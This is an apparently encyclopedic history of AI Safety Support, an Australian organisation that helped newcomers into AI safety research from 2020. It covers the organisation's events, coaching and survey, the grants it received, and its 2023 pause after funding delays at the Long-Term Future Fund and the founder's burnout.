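# AI Safety Support: its founding, its services and its closure in 2023

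## How AI Safety Support began in 2020

AI Safety Support (AISS) was a small Australian organisation that helped newcomers get into research on the risks of artificial intelligence. JJ Hepburn and Linda Linsefors started it in 2020. They ran online events, gave career advice and kept a calendar and a list of resources, and AISS later added health coaching. In July 2023 Hepburn announced that AISS would pause indefinitely. AI Safety Support Ltd, the charity that had housed the project, stayed open.

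AI safety is research and other work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Hepburn and Linsefors were most concerned with catastrophe and human extinction, and they defined the field broadly. According to *Discussion Days*, AISS's page on its main series of events, participants could bring anything from governance and strategy to technical research. They could also bring work on understanding humans better to help with alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

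AISS was a field-building project from the start. Field-building means bringing people, training, money and contacts into a research field, as opposed to doing the research. Ryan Kidd, who works on the research training programme MATS, describes it as building "the organizations, talent pipelines, and infrastructure" needed to develop AI safely.

### What a newcomer found in 2020

In 2020, the field of AI safety was about twenty years old and still small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of its first organisations, was founded in 2000 under another name. The online chronology *Timeline of AI safety* names fewer than twenty organisations in its summary of the years up to 2019, and several of those were funders or policy centres. Paid research posts were scarce. Funding for individuals was somewhat easier to find. According to the same chronology, the Long-Term Future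 Fund, which makes grants for work on long-term risks, turned increasingly to individuals in 2020, while larger funders backed established organisations. But a person with a grant to study alone still had no colleagues or supervisor.

One writer later recalled that the usual advice in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, and to talk to AI safety researchers. Linsefors said this surprised her, because MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had all had public reading guides since at least 2017, when she began to study the subject. She had found the Berkeley guide very useful, and thought too few people knew about the guides. That would explain why the two recollections differ, and it suggests that a good part of the problem for newcomers was finding what other people had already written.

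Structured teaching hardly existed. AI Safety Support's page of allied groups listed a weekly reading group at AISafety.com, a student group at Stanford, and AI Safety Camp, where small teams tried out a research project. It also listed the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, which housed people working on charitable projects and was named after effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources. There was also a summer school in Prague. Beginners who missed the dates or could not travel had to plan their studies alone.

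### The founders' earlier work

Linsefors trained as a physicist. *Duration of inflation and conditions at the bounce* (Linsefors and Barrau, 2013), written at a laboratory in Grenoble, is about loop quantum cosmology, a theory in which the universe contracted and rebounded where standard cosmology has a Big Bang. Linsefors and Barrau calculated how long inflation, the early burst of rapid expansion, should have lasted under this theory. They treated the state of an oscillating field before the rebound as random and found that the universe most probably grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) roughly 145 times over, well over the 65 that observations require.

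She began organising because she wanted to find other AI safety researchers to work with. In November 2017 she went to an effective altruism conference in London to look for what the organisers' account calls a "multiplayer solution", one that would also help others in the same position. AI Safety Camp came out of her conversations there. She and four people she met at the conference or shortly afterwards formed a team within a week, and they held the first camp in Gran Canaria in April 2018.

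The organisers had planned a small pilot camp in a flat for twelve. Thirty-two people applied, so they rented a whole hostel, accepted 25 and hosted 21. Participants chose their own topics, prepared online for about six weeks and then spent ten days working in five teams. The camp cost €11,572 in total. One stated goal was a clear path from "interested/concerned" to "active researcher", which is close to what AISS later set out to provide by other means. Most of the original organisers were exhausted afterwards and had no plans to lead a second camp soon, and some of the participants took over.

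In August 2019 Linsefors ran two events at the EA Hotel in Blackpool. She wrote in *Two AI Safety events at EA Hotel in August* (2019) that she had studied machine learning and AI safety independently for about two years and had interned at MIRI. The first event was a workshop for beginners, with an optional opening day on the basics of machine learning. It was free because MIRI paid for it. The second was an "unconference", where the participants fill an empty timetable themselves. To keep the discussion at a high level, she limited it to people with some previous involvement in the field. She planned another unconference in Blackpool for 2020, but because of the pandemic she scheduled it online for 13 to 17 May.

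Hepburn's earlier record is much thinner. In a 2020 fundraising post for AI Safety Support, Linsefors wrote that both founders had organised similar events before, and gave AI Safety Camps as the example.

### The founding dates and the two legal bodies

AISS has several possible founding dates. According to its founders, it had a web page from May 2020 and in October became an incorporated association in Australia, a simple legal form for clubs and small non-profit groups. The project had been running for half a year when Linsefors announced it to the effective altruism community on 19 November, the date given on EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*.

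AI Safety Support Ltd is a separate body and almost certainly a later one. CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd* (2026), an entry in a database of Australian charities and funders, says Hepburn and Linsefors founded the charity in 2020, but that year fits the project better than the company. Australia issues company numbers in roughly rising order. AI Safety Support Ltd's number is 653 039 984, and the Australian Business Register's *Current details for ABN 43 649 470 584* shows a company with a lower number, 649 470 584, active from 15 April 2021. AI Safety Support Ltd was therefore probably formed after that date, at least six months after the association. The earliest accounts in the CivicGraph entry are for 2021, which is consistent with this.

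The project and the charity are easy to confuse. Hepburn paused the project in 2023, but the charity would go on supporting several other projects, according to AI Safety Support's closing notice.

### What the November announcement offered

The founders said they wanted to fill gaps in the "AI Safety career pipeline", the route from first interest to paid research. In the announcement, AI Safety Support promised practical help to people early in a research career or moving from another field, so that they could meet the community and test whether the work suited them. The founders also wanted to "reduce friction" in what people were already trying to do. They took newcomers' motivation for granted and did not aim to persuade anyone that AI was dangerous. New people could book a call with either founder. The founders admitted that they didn't have all the answers but thought they could offer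 "a better map of the career landscape".

The AI Safety Discussion Days were the oldest service and grew directly out of the online unconference in May. Linsefors (2020), in *AI Safety Discussion Days*, announced the first for Sunday 7 June. It was to run from midnight to midnight in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) to include every time zone, and anyone could add a talk, a discussion or a workshop to the timetable.

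She also listed ways it might fail. The timetable might stay empty, or there might not be enough to talk about every month. The lack of any entry requirement worried her most. Junior researchers could learn a lot by listening to senior ones, she thought, but the conversation might sink to the level of the least informed person present. She had kept beginners and experienced people in separate events in Blackpool, but online she put them together and meant to rely on good moderation. If that failed, she could mark sessions as suitable for beginners.

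The format soon changed. By August the all-day meeting had shrunk to five hours with two talks, and by October to three and a half hours. *Online AI Safety Discussion Day*, the programme for 12 October, shows how the time was divided:

- 90 minutes for a welcome, a talk by the researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan and a short break
- 60 minutes of one-to-one conversations between people paired at random, again with a break
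- 60 minutes of group discussion, on topics that participants proposed and an algorithm used to sort them into groups

From October, two short Discussion Days a month, held at different hours, replaced the single long day as the way to reach people on every continent. The November announcement scheduled one for the second Monday, from 18:00 to 21:30 UTC, for people in Europe, Africa and the Americas, and the other for the fourth Monday, from 08:00 to 11:30 UTC, for people in Asia, the Pacific, Europe and Africa. December had only the first of these.

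The founders preferred live talks because they believed that conversation was the better way to share an idea at an early stage, with blog posts and papers coming later. The speakers in *Discussion Days* shared early ideas of this kind. Vanessa Kosoy presented a draft proposal for a system that learns people's preferences by asking them questions. Koen Holtman argued that researchers could make plenty of progress on safety by using mainstream models of machine intelligence and treating safety as a systems engineering problem, without a revolution in how they thought about the subject. On 23 November, four days after the announcement, a team from AI Safety Camp was due to present unfinished work on extracting human preferences from what a trained AI agent had already learned, and to ask for advice on extending it.

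The Discussion Days mixed beginners and experts. AISS told presenters to aim for whatever was useful to themselves and not to worry too much about whether everyone could follow, since someone would inevitably be "either a bit lost or bored". This made the events better suited to a junior researcher with an idea to test than to somebody who had just heard of the field. The page gives no attendance figures, so it is hard to tell how many beginners or experts came. Its last dated entry is 11 January 2021.

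Two other services gathered scattered information. One was a shared calendar of every online event the founders knew of on AI safety or a related subject, whoever ran it. The other was *Lots of Links*, a list of resources in which Linsefors tried to collect all the study guides, research agendas and similar material "scattered around the internet". She was adding to it and asking readers to report omissions in November 2020, and was still updating it in December 2024. The list works best for readers who already know what to look for. In it, Linsefors calls the field "a bit of a mess" and sends people who feel overwhelmed elsewhere for guidance.

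The founders called the new mentorship programme an experiment. They had spoken to people who wanted a mentor and others who were willing to be one, and proposed to match them. Mentors had to be in at least the third year of a PhD or be independent researchers with a few publications. This bar was deliberately low because, according to the announcement, AI safety was so new that such people were already more senior than most. Mentees faced no entry requirement, though it would be harder to find more knowledgeable mentors for those with more experience. The same person could sign up as both a mentor and a mentee.

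Mentors and mentees could offer or request whatever they liked, but AI Safety Support urged mentees to be as specific as possible, for example by naming a research project they wanted to do. Sign-up closed on 30 November. The founders planned to pair people in December, with mentoring to start in January at the earliest. Whether they ran a second round would depend on interest in the first.

Andrei Alexandru set up the AI Alignment Slack, a group on a chat service that sorts conversations into channels. AISS helped the group grow and used it between events. Members used one channel to continue conversations from the Discussion Days and another to ask the most recent speaker questions. Other channels were for introductions, finding study partners and discussing particular branches of research. In a channel for graduate school applications, students interested in AI safety could tell one another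 where they were applying, so that more of them might end up in the same programme and have company there.

### The first appeal for donations

This work depended on the two founders' time. One had spent most working hours on AISS since April 2020 and the other since June. They wrote that they could not continue while also holding other jobs. Most of the people they helped were students with little or no income, so charging for the services was hardly an option. The founders needed donations, mainly to pay themselves.

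Their legal position made gifts harder to get. Linsefors had posted an appeal for AI Safety Support, probably before October, since the Discussion Days were still monthly. In it she reported two pledges, one from Canada and one from the United States. Both donors would give only if their gifts were tax-deductible, so AISS was looking for a fiscal sponsor as well as funds.

In 2020 AISS needed a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project with no charity of its own. According to Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, the sponsor holds the funds, pays salaries and expenses, files the returns and checks that the money goes to a charitable purpose. Sponsors usually take a fee. Ashgro, which sponsors AI safety projects, charges a percentage of the funding it receives for each one. AI Safety Support Ltd later sponsored other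 people's projects.

By November the founders had found at least a partial solution in Rethink Charity, which could accept gifts on their behalf and make them tax-deductible in the two countries where the pledges had come from. Donors had to state that the money was for AISS, and anyone giving more than $1,000 was asked to write first. Donors could make smaller regular gifts through Patreon and Ko-fi, two websites for supporting people's work, both of which took a cut. People could also send money directly.

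The founders also said in the announcement that a "large-ish" donation they were expecting had been delayed for an unknown length of time, which made any gift in the meantime especially useful. In the earlier appeal, Linsefors had put AISS's other plans on hold until there was enough money for at least a year, including a survey of the obstacles people met in AI safety careers. The founders were still asking readers for money to continue when they opened the mentorship programme in November, and the first large grants came in 2021.

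## Coaching, a survey and the first large grants, 2021 to 2022

In early 2021 AISS ran the survey that its founders had put on hold for lack of money. The AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey asked people interested in the field what they needed and what was holding them back. Linsefors had a first batch of answers by 4 March, and the form was still open in late May.

Most respondents were strangers to AISS. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a later outside analysis that used the data, assumed that AISS had surveyed people it had already worked with. Linsefors corrected this in a comment, writing that AISS had spread the survey as widely as it could and that, judging by the timing of the responses, about half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety.

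### What people in industry and academia asked for

Linsefors never got round to analysing the data herself. More than a year later, an outside analyst compared the answers from people in industry with those from people in academia. The question "What would help you?" had answers from 89 people in industry and 31 academics, and "What information are you missing?" had answers from 38 and 27 respectively.

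People in industry were much more interested than academics in jobs, internships and fellowships, and in signalling value, roughly how good a step looks to a future employer or funder. Academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews of the field and project ideas. They were also less concerned about funding, which surprised the analyst. One possible reason is that many academics already have a salary or stipend, while a software engineer who leaves a job to study AI safety has to replace the lost income.

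The samples are too small to reliably show small differences between industry and academia. For an answer that about half of all respondents gave, the gap would have to be about 20 percentage points on the first question, and about 25 on the second, before chance became an unlikely explanation, even if AISS had picked its respondents at random.

The respondents to the AISS survey were people who came across it and chose to fill it in, not a random sample, and perhaps half of them followed the same YouTuber. The results therefore can't show how common any obstacle was among everyone who wanted to enter the field. People who had already given up were unlikely to answer. Nearly as many academics answered the second question as the first, but fewer than half as many people in industry did, and those who answered the second may have differed from the rest. Respondents also chose their own category,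 although the analyst pointed out that industry and academia overlap.

The two complaints also appear in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a set of notes on conversations with people in and around the field. Richard, a former researcher, named money as the biggest barrier. Logan, who had funding to study another researcher's work, said that lots of people wanted to do something but had no idea what. The interviewer warned that this was not a random sample either, so the interviews support the survey only by showing that each problem affected some people.

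### Linsefors answers the wish list

One survey question invited people to name anything they would like help with and to "give us your wish list". Linsefors emailed her replies to everyone who had responded before 4 March and left an email address. She published the replies on 28 May 2021.

Some of what respondents asked for already existed. One person wanted an online course in AI safety with tough problem sets, quizzes and tests. Linsefors linked to one whose project had ended for lack of funding, though as far as she knew the finished lessons and their quizzes still worked. Another respondent wanted to do research with someone more experienced. Linsefors suggested AI Safety Camp and internships at research groups, though the internships were usually very competitive. She added that AISS would probably run its mentorship programme again, but she did not know when.

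One respondent believed that economics had a lot to offer AI safety but struggled to see any opportunities. Linsefors agreed that other fields could probably contribute a great deal, but confirmed that no established line of safety research built on them. The respondent would have to find a research question without existing work to follow. Linsefors acknowledged that this was hard and offered more help.

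Somebody else just wanted to have decent pay and job security and to see the results of their work. She replied that junior researchers generally don't get job security. People who needed it could take a well-paid job in another field and save money to fund their own research, or somebody else's, later. She could not promise results either, because any researcher might be pursuing a dead end. She advised anyone who would be unhappy with this not to do research.

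She was just as direct with someone who wanted employers to state the qualifications they looked for. She wrote that nobody knew exactly what a safety researcher needed to know, but that having one's own research ideas mattered most for getting a job. Even internships often required applicants to write a research proposal.

In her later comment, Linsefors recalled that a "substantial fraction" of respondents had wanted help that already existed but that they didn't know about. She could no longer remember the percentage but thought it was "in the range 20%-70%". That range is so wide that lack of awareness could have been a minor problem or the main one. Her published replies can't narrow it, because she included only wishes she had something useful to say about. One reader asked whether she would publish the rest.

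Still, her recollection fits her remark that too few people knew about the public reading guides. Someone who knows a list such as *Lots of Links* can point a newcomer to the right entry during a conversation.

### Career calls and health coaching

Linsefors left AISS in 2021. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, she wrote that she had to leave a few months after the survey, "under pretty bad circumstances", and that this "was not the fault of anyone working for AISS". After she left, Hepburn and Shay Gestal, a health coach who worked in partnership with AISS, did most of the organisation's public work.

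Hepburn continued to give career calls. He told the interviewer in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* that he met about two new people a week on average, mostly early-career researchers. At that rate, he would have met around a hundred in a year. The interview notes contain no figures on how many of them went on to do research, so the number shows demand for the calls but is little evidence of their effect.

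Much of this work consisted of introductions. Hepburn tried to work out who should talk to whom and made it easy for them to talk, since people are reluctant to approach a possible mentor or colleague who might turn them down. After a call, he followed up to keep people to their plans. He had also learned to ask for smaller steps. People always procrastinated when he suggested applying to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), so he began suggesting that they draft an application instead, which at least got them to read the form.

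Newcomers also heard about the calls from one another. One person, who had found online advice about what to study but not about how to pay the bills in the meantime, booked a call after another user recommended AISS's coaching page. AISS also had a newsletter but does not seem to have published readership figures.

Gestal had been coaching people in AI safety before AISS expanded the service. That spring, Linsefors had recommended her to a survey respondent who wanted a "cure for executive function issues", meaning trouble with planning and starting tasks. In December 2021 Gestal announced that the partnership with AISS and a generous donation allowed her to coach many more people. The coaching was free and open to anyone working on AI safety.

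Clients began with a 15-minute introductory call and could then have continuing sessions about changing their habits and daily life, in areas such as sleep, stress, focus, nutrition, exercise and desk set-up. Gestal helped clients work towards their own goals and held them to account. She was not a doctor, and the sessions were not meant to diagnose or treat anything.

Gestal offered this to researchers for their well-being and because she hoped healthier people would get more done. She gave no client numbers but published three anonymous testimonials. One came from a client who had suffered from fatigue and joint problems for about two years and had made almost no progress with doctors. The client was not yet fully healthy but felt able to tell what had been going wrong, and was relieved to leave much of the thinking about it to someone else. Testimonials that a coach selects can't show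 how well the coaching worked in general, or whether it led to more research.

### Hepburn's advice to newcomers

In July 2021 Hepburn also wrote advice for people who wanted to do AI safety research on their own. He told them to "just do a project", arguing that they spent too long preparing because they felt they needed more mathematics or programming first, or a mentor and a lot of computing power.

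Hepburn argued that somebody who spends six months on prerequisites produces nothing that anyone else wants to read, so spending those months on a research project that fails leaves the field no worse off. The failed project also teaches the person how to plan and manage research, so their next one is likely to go better. Hepburn also thought that people learned techniques better when they needed them. He had read machine learning papers and believed he understood them, but when he tried to use the methods, he found that he didn't.

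He suggested a way of finding a project:

- Read papers and posts with the intention of getting distracted, and follow whatever seems interesting.
- Write down questions, gaps and disagreements instead of taking notes.
- Look for answers in the references. If there are none, or if nobody has explained the matter clearly, that is an opening for a project.
- Expand the better questions, perhaps to a page with some experiments that might answer them.
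- Work on the question that keeps coming back, even if nobody else seems to care about it.

One commenter objected that some people don't feel held back enough. A beginner might attempt a project in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, without first taking an introductory course. Another reader thought that such a person would soon notice the problem and take the course. The first commenter doubted this, because a beginner may believe that machine learning always means adjusting settings until something works, or may not know that an algorithm is silently clipping the rewards they carefully designed.

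Hepburn accepted that the advice doesn't suit everyone. When in doubt, he would still start with the harder project and fall back on the course if necessary. That works only if people can tell that they are failing and why, which the commenter doubted. A beginner who could ask someone experienced would be in a much better position, and Hepburn's calls could help beginners find such a person.

He next wrote two EA Forum posts about how the field treated applicants, *Enabling more feedback* (10 December 2021) and *The Application is not the Applicant* (17 January 2022). He explained his views on the subjects of both posts in his interview for *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*.

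He worried that a lack of feedback drives people away. He knew people whom the LTFF had rejected without explanation and who would not apply again. He acknowledged that assessing people takes a lot of time and money, and that some get only one chance. Reviewers also have to justify whom they hire, so they worry more about taking on a weak candidate than about missing a good one. Another interviewee, who remained anonymous, had found trying to enter the field demoralising and proposed that organisations assign someone on their operations staff to explain rejections.

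Hepburn argued that people should not treat a rejection as a verdict on the person, partly because of his own experience of hiring. After advertising a role, he spoke to a number of the applicants, including some he had rejected, and the conversations changed how he ranked them. One applicant had written that they were a member of a group when they had founded it. Another had assumed that Hepburn would look them up on Google. He did not say how many rankings changed, so his account shows that written applications can mislead, but not how often they do.

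He thought some people were capable but had no way to prove it. Much of the discussion of AI safety takes place on the forum LessWrong, but nobody can put "I read Less Wrong a lot" on an application. The usual way to gain credentials takes many years, through a first degree, a master's in machine learning and then a PhD. Small differences can also add up, because someone ranked 53rd for a prestigious programme with 50 places misses out and then looks weaker when applying for the next one.

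In *Uncommon career advice*, Hepburn attributed most rejections to a "failure to demonstrate" the qualities a job requires, which an applicant may nonetheless have. He therefore advised people to apply more often than seemed sensible, since applying is a skill that improves with practice. He also suggested that even first-year undergraduates draft applications for jobs they might want years later, to see what they lacked while they still had time to address it.

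But he said in the interview that if funders lowered the bar for researchers, they would need to keep the weaker ones somewhat apart, perhaps by having them work from home or in a separate office, so that they didn't "pull the community down".

### Who paid for it

Four grants totaling $505,000 supported AISS's own work in 2021 and 2022. That total excludes money the charity held for other projects, such as MATS.

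| Date | Payer | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $200,000 | General support |
| July 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $25,000 | Six months' salary for Hepburn |
| February 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | $80,000 | Health coaching |
| May 2022 | Future Fund | $200,000 | Not given in EA Forum's summary |

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is one of the main funders of work on AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) describes how the first grant came about. Six recommenders estimated how much good each additional sum would do at each organisation. Tallinn and a second donor, Jed McCaleb, decided how far to rely on each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. The process favours organisations that at least one recommender is excited about over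 those that everybody mildly likes. AISS's $200,000 grant was the median of the 27 listed for Tallinn.

Rethink Charity, which already accepted donations for AISS, was to receive the money. The announcement warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons, but Hepburn later confirmed that AISS had received money from the fund, and the EA Forum counts the full $200,000 as received.

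The LTFF's first grant was much smaller and went to "AISS Inc", presumably the association the founders had set up in 2020. The LTFF's report on that round, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), states that the grant was to let Hepburn continue his one-to-one support for early-career researchers and "transition AI Safety Support". It gives both July and 2 October 2021 as the payout date.

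Evan Hubinger, the LTFF fund manager who wrote up the grant, said that AISS had an "unclear future" and that the money was meant to support Hepburn whatever happened to the organisation. Hepburn expected to need a day job without the grant, which would have disappointed Hubinger. Hubinger had no strong view on what Hepburn should do next and thought other operations roles might suit him too. He did not explain why AISS's future was unclear or mention the $200,000 from Tallinn.

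The two funders were not fully independent, because Tallinn gave the LTFF $675,000 in the same round in which he supported AISS. The LTFF has since closed, and EA Funds' page *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs visitors to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

The LTFF listed the grant for health coaching under Hepburn's name and published it only in 2023, so it is easy to miss. EA Forum's summary of AISS's funding, which stops at July 2022 and includes just $25,000 from EA Funds, omits it. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) confirms the sum of $80,000 and dates the decision to February 2022. The grant was meant to improve the health of people working on AI safety "and thus capacity/productivity", much as Gestal had described it. Gestal had already mentioned a generous donation in December, so the coaching probably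 had an earlier donor as well.

The last of the four grants was $200,000 from the Future Fund. AISS had received it by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's summary. If the Future Fund attached no conditions, the grant doubled what AISS had received for general support. The Future Fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022.

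## How the money ran out and the work stopped in 2023

AISS launched its last new service, aisafety.training, on 17 January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed. AISS's *Announcing aisafety.training* describes it as a public website listing AI safety programmes, conferences and other events. AISS had kept the list privately for some time and used it in career calls. The public version showed the events by application deadline, on a timeline and in a table.

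Newcomers could use the site to find programmes without relying on somebody they knew to mention them, and organisers could check for clashes before choosing dates. Readers could add missing events through a form and send corrections by email. They could also subscribe to automatic daily or weekly emails about new or updated events, and AISS's newsletter offered a monthly reminder. The quality of the alerts depended on the list, so AISS asked for volunteers to spend a few hours a week looking for announcements and processing what readers sent in.

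### Funding after the collapse of FTX

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted by Reynolds (2022) in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The American Bankruptcy Institute later summarised a Reuters report that some university researchers never got the money the fund had promised them, while others were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to.

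It is not clear whether AISS received all of its own grant from the Future Fund. The EA Forum summary that counts it as received cites only the Future Fund's list of grants, which is not a record of payments. Hepburn later wrote that AISS had received funding from the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but did not mention the Future Fund. The omission proves little because he was describing his experience as an applicant. He did not name FTX's collapse as a reason for closing AISS.

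The collapse made things harder at the LTFF, where AISS had applied for more money. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that more people applied, and that each decision became harder and mattered more because there was less money in the field. She added that at least one fund manager was "overwhelmingly busy" with the aftermath. At the end of 2022, the LTFF raised its standard for grants to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*.

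### The announcement and Hepburn's explanation

On 30 July 2023, Hepburn announced that AISS was on an "indefinite pause". He said it had already been on pause "for a while" and he wanted to make this official. AISS was still launching a website in January, so the pause must have begun between then and July.

The post's title referred to shutting down, but Hepburn explained that he called it a pause because AISS might reopen in some form, possibly under someone else. Lack of funding was only one factor in the decision, and he was not looking for offers of money. He kept the post short because he expected that he would never publish it if he waited to write a longer explanation.

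When a reader asked whether burnout or a lack of funds had caused the closure, Hepburn said it was both. AISS had run out of money while waiting for the LTFF to decide on its application. By then, even with full funding, he would not have wanted to be running the project when it next needed money, so he had not asked for funding in the announcement.

He also described a conversation from a few weeks earlier with someone who could have personally funded AISS for a year. The donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not yet decided. The donor assumed that the LTFF had enough money, so it must have some concern about AISS that the donor didn't know about. Hepburn did not find out that the LTFF was itself low on funds until a few days after the announcement. He wrote that if he had known this during the conversation, he could have told the donor, which would have helped with both AISS's funding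 problem and the LTFF's.

The donor's reasoning made sense at the time. The LTFF had supported AISS before and presumably knew its work. It had also made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023, so an outsider had little reason to think it was short of money. Its website promised applicants an answer within eight weeks, and typically in four. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Linchuan Zhang (2023) apologised when a critic pointed out that the promise was still on the site. Doubts about the application were therefore a natural explanation for a late answer.

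But when a fund has too little money, applications that its managers like also have to wait, so an outsider can't tell from a delay whether the managers have doubts or can't afford the grant. The delay may still have meant that AISS was not among the LTFF's favourites, because the fund was holding back the weaker of the applications it liked. That is a much milder judgement than the hidden concern the donor imagined.

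### The LTFF's shortage of money and time

The fund's managers began to explain the shortage publicly around the time of Hepburn's announcement. From March to May 2023, the LTFF spent about $1 million a month on average. On 3 July it had $992,870.53 in reserve, enough for roughly one more month. It temporarily put on hold about the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, was also switching from a fixed grant to matching. It would add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. In an update that August, EA Funds estimated that donors would give the LTFF about $120,000 a month at the current rate, which the matching would raise to $360,000. The LTFF could find about $1 million worth of good projects a month, so it expected to leave about $640,000 of that unfunded.

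Competition for this money was growing. Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, appealed for donations to the LTFF and a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund. They attributed low donations largely to the FTX crash and the needs of other organisations, and partly to falling technology shares and cryptocurrencies. In the same appeal, the fund manager Oliver Habryka wrote that many MATS participants had applied for money to continue their research, and that their applications were urgent and unusually good. AISS had spent three years helping people reach the point where they could make such applications.

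The LTFF was also short of staff time. Applications had risen from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023. Most fund managers had other jobs and worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week, and EA Funds had only one full-time employee, Parikh. Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, assigned the applications, tracked deadlines and gave a second opinion on most decisions. She acknowledged that this had made her a bottleneck.

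Some of the pressure came from a change Bergal had made as chair, when she replaced the LTFF's three application rounds a year with applications at any time. She still believed this had brought in good projects that other funders would have missed, but it also gave part-time managers far more applications and separate deadlines to keep up with. Bergal took "a fair share of the blame" and apologised to the applicants affected. She thought the fund had been much less reliable over the past year, especially in the eight months since FTX's collapse.

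The fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. Bergal calculated a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history, but called it very unstable and wrote that a small number of applications had taken a very long time. Hepburn did not say how long AISS waited, but at least one other applicant was also left without news. In the comments on the fund's April 2023 report, someone who had applied at the end of April wrote that they had emailed twice in four months without a reply. The fund apologised for missing the emails and sent an explanation.

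The LTFF's managers disagreed about how bad this was. In the September question session, the critic called the malfunctioning severe. Zhang thought the criticism very fair, but Parikh did not. He had heard similar complaints about other funders, and the LTFF had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in 16 months with mostly part-time staff. A commenter with experience of traditional charity fundraising guessed that about 80% of foundations took longer than two months to respond. Zhang and Parikh did agree that the fund should have given applicants more accurate expectations, which was close to Hepburn's complaint.

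### Was AISS above the usual bar?

Hepburn interpreted the delay more favourably than the donor had. He reasoned that the LTFF would already have rejected AISS if it had been below the fund's normal bar.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published in August 2023, explains how the fund decided which grants to approve. One manager scored each application from −5 to +5, other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. The fund raised this threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and to 2.9 in July 2023.

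Zhang's account of the delays partly supports Hepburn. While the LTFF waited for more money, it held applications that scored above its old bar but below the new one, and tried to refer them to other funders. If AISS was in this group, it presumably scored between 2.5 and 2.9. That would have been enough for a grant at any time before the LTFF last raised its bar, so Hepburn would have been right.

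But the fund would also not have rejected an application that it had not finished assessing. It was behind with its work, and AISS may have been harder to assess than most applicants. Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, wrote in reply to Bergal that new organisations with substantial budgets took a particularly long time to evaluate, so the fund was more likely to support individuals. AISS fits this description only in part, because it was about three years old and the LTFF already knew it.

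Hepburn did not say how he learned about the shortage. If someone at the LTFF told him that it caused the delay in AISS's case, his conclusion is probably correct. But he may have read about it in the fund's public posts, which appeared at about the same time, and inferred that it applied to AISS. His conclusion is plausible, but he gave no score or decision that would confirm it.

### Why he asked for better communication first

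Hepburn thought better communication would be much easier to achieve than faster decisions, though he acknowledged that his experience might seem to call for speed. He also thought better communication would help applicants however long a decision took. The conversation with the donor is a good example. The LTFF could not have approved a grant it had no money for, but it could have told Hepburn why he was waiting.

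Hepburn later developed the argument in *Uncommon career advice*. An applicant who expects a decision in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off, he wrote, than one who expects it in 90 and gets it in 85. The second applicant waits much longer but can plan. He thought publishing average response times made matters worse. Five days past the average, an applicant still doesn't know whether the decision is late or whether it is acceptable to ask.

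He had been in this position himself. He lost a lot of sleep waiting for a reply from someone on the other side of the world who he knew was probably overwhelmed too. He worried about when to send another email, because he didn't want to seem pushy to the person deciding whether he would keep his job. Looking back, he thought he had given up before he realised it. If he ever applied again, he would set his own deadline and withdraw the application the day after it passed.

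Hepburn also described how he would run a fund. It would accept applications and donations together for 90 days and then close both, so that the managers would have a fixed budget and set of projects to rank. They would announce decisions by a date that was "embarrassingly achievable", and would publish how much applicants had asked for and how much the fund had paid out. Applicants would then know whether they had been rejected because the fund was short of money, and might help to raise more.

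One commenter objected that some of the most valuable grants needed a very quick answer, while other good applications took too long to assess within a round. Hepburn agreed that his fund would not suit such cases and thought separate funds should handle them. Bergal had herself listed a return to rounds as one way the LTFF might improve.

The response to the LTFF's public appeal gives his argument some support. Zhang and Parikh published the appeal on 29 August, a month after AISS announced its pause. By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million in donations and firm promises, which Open Philanthropy's matching brought to about $3.3 million. Zhang no longer considered the fund very short of money for the next six months. Donors responded when they heard about the shortage, although the matching gave them another reason to donate then.

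### Money, burnout or both

One commenter on the announcement wrote that, as far as they knew, AISS had closed "100% because of lack of funding". They added that restarting was not easy, because people who don't get paid tend to leave. Hepburn named burnout as well as lack of funding, and his account should carry more weight because he made the decision.

In his case the two were closely connected. He wrote that a core part of the decision was that he "didn't want to have to be an applicant again". In a comment on the August update from EA Funds, he also called his experience with the organisation a significant part of the decision. A representative apologised in reply.

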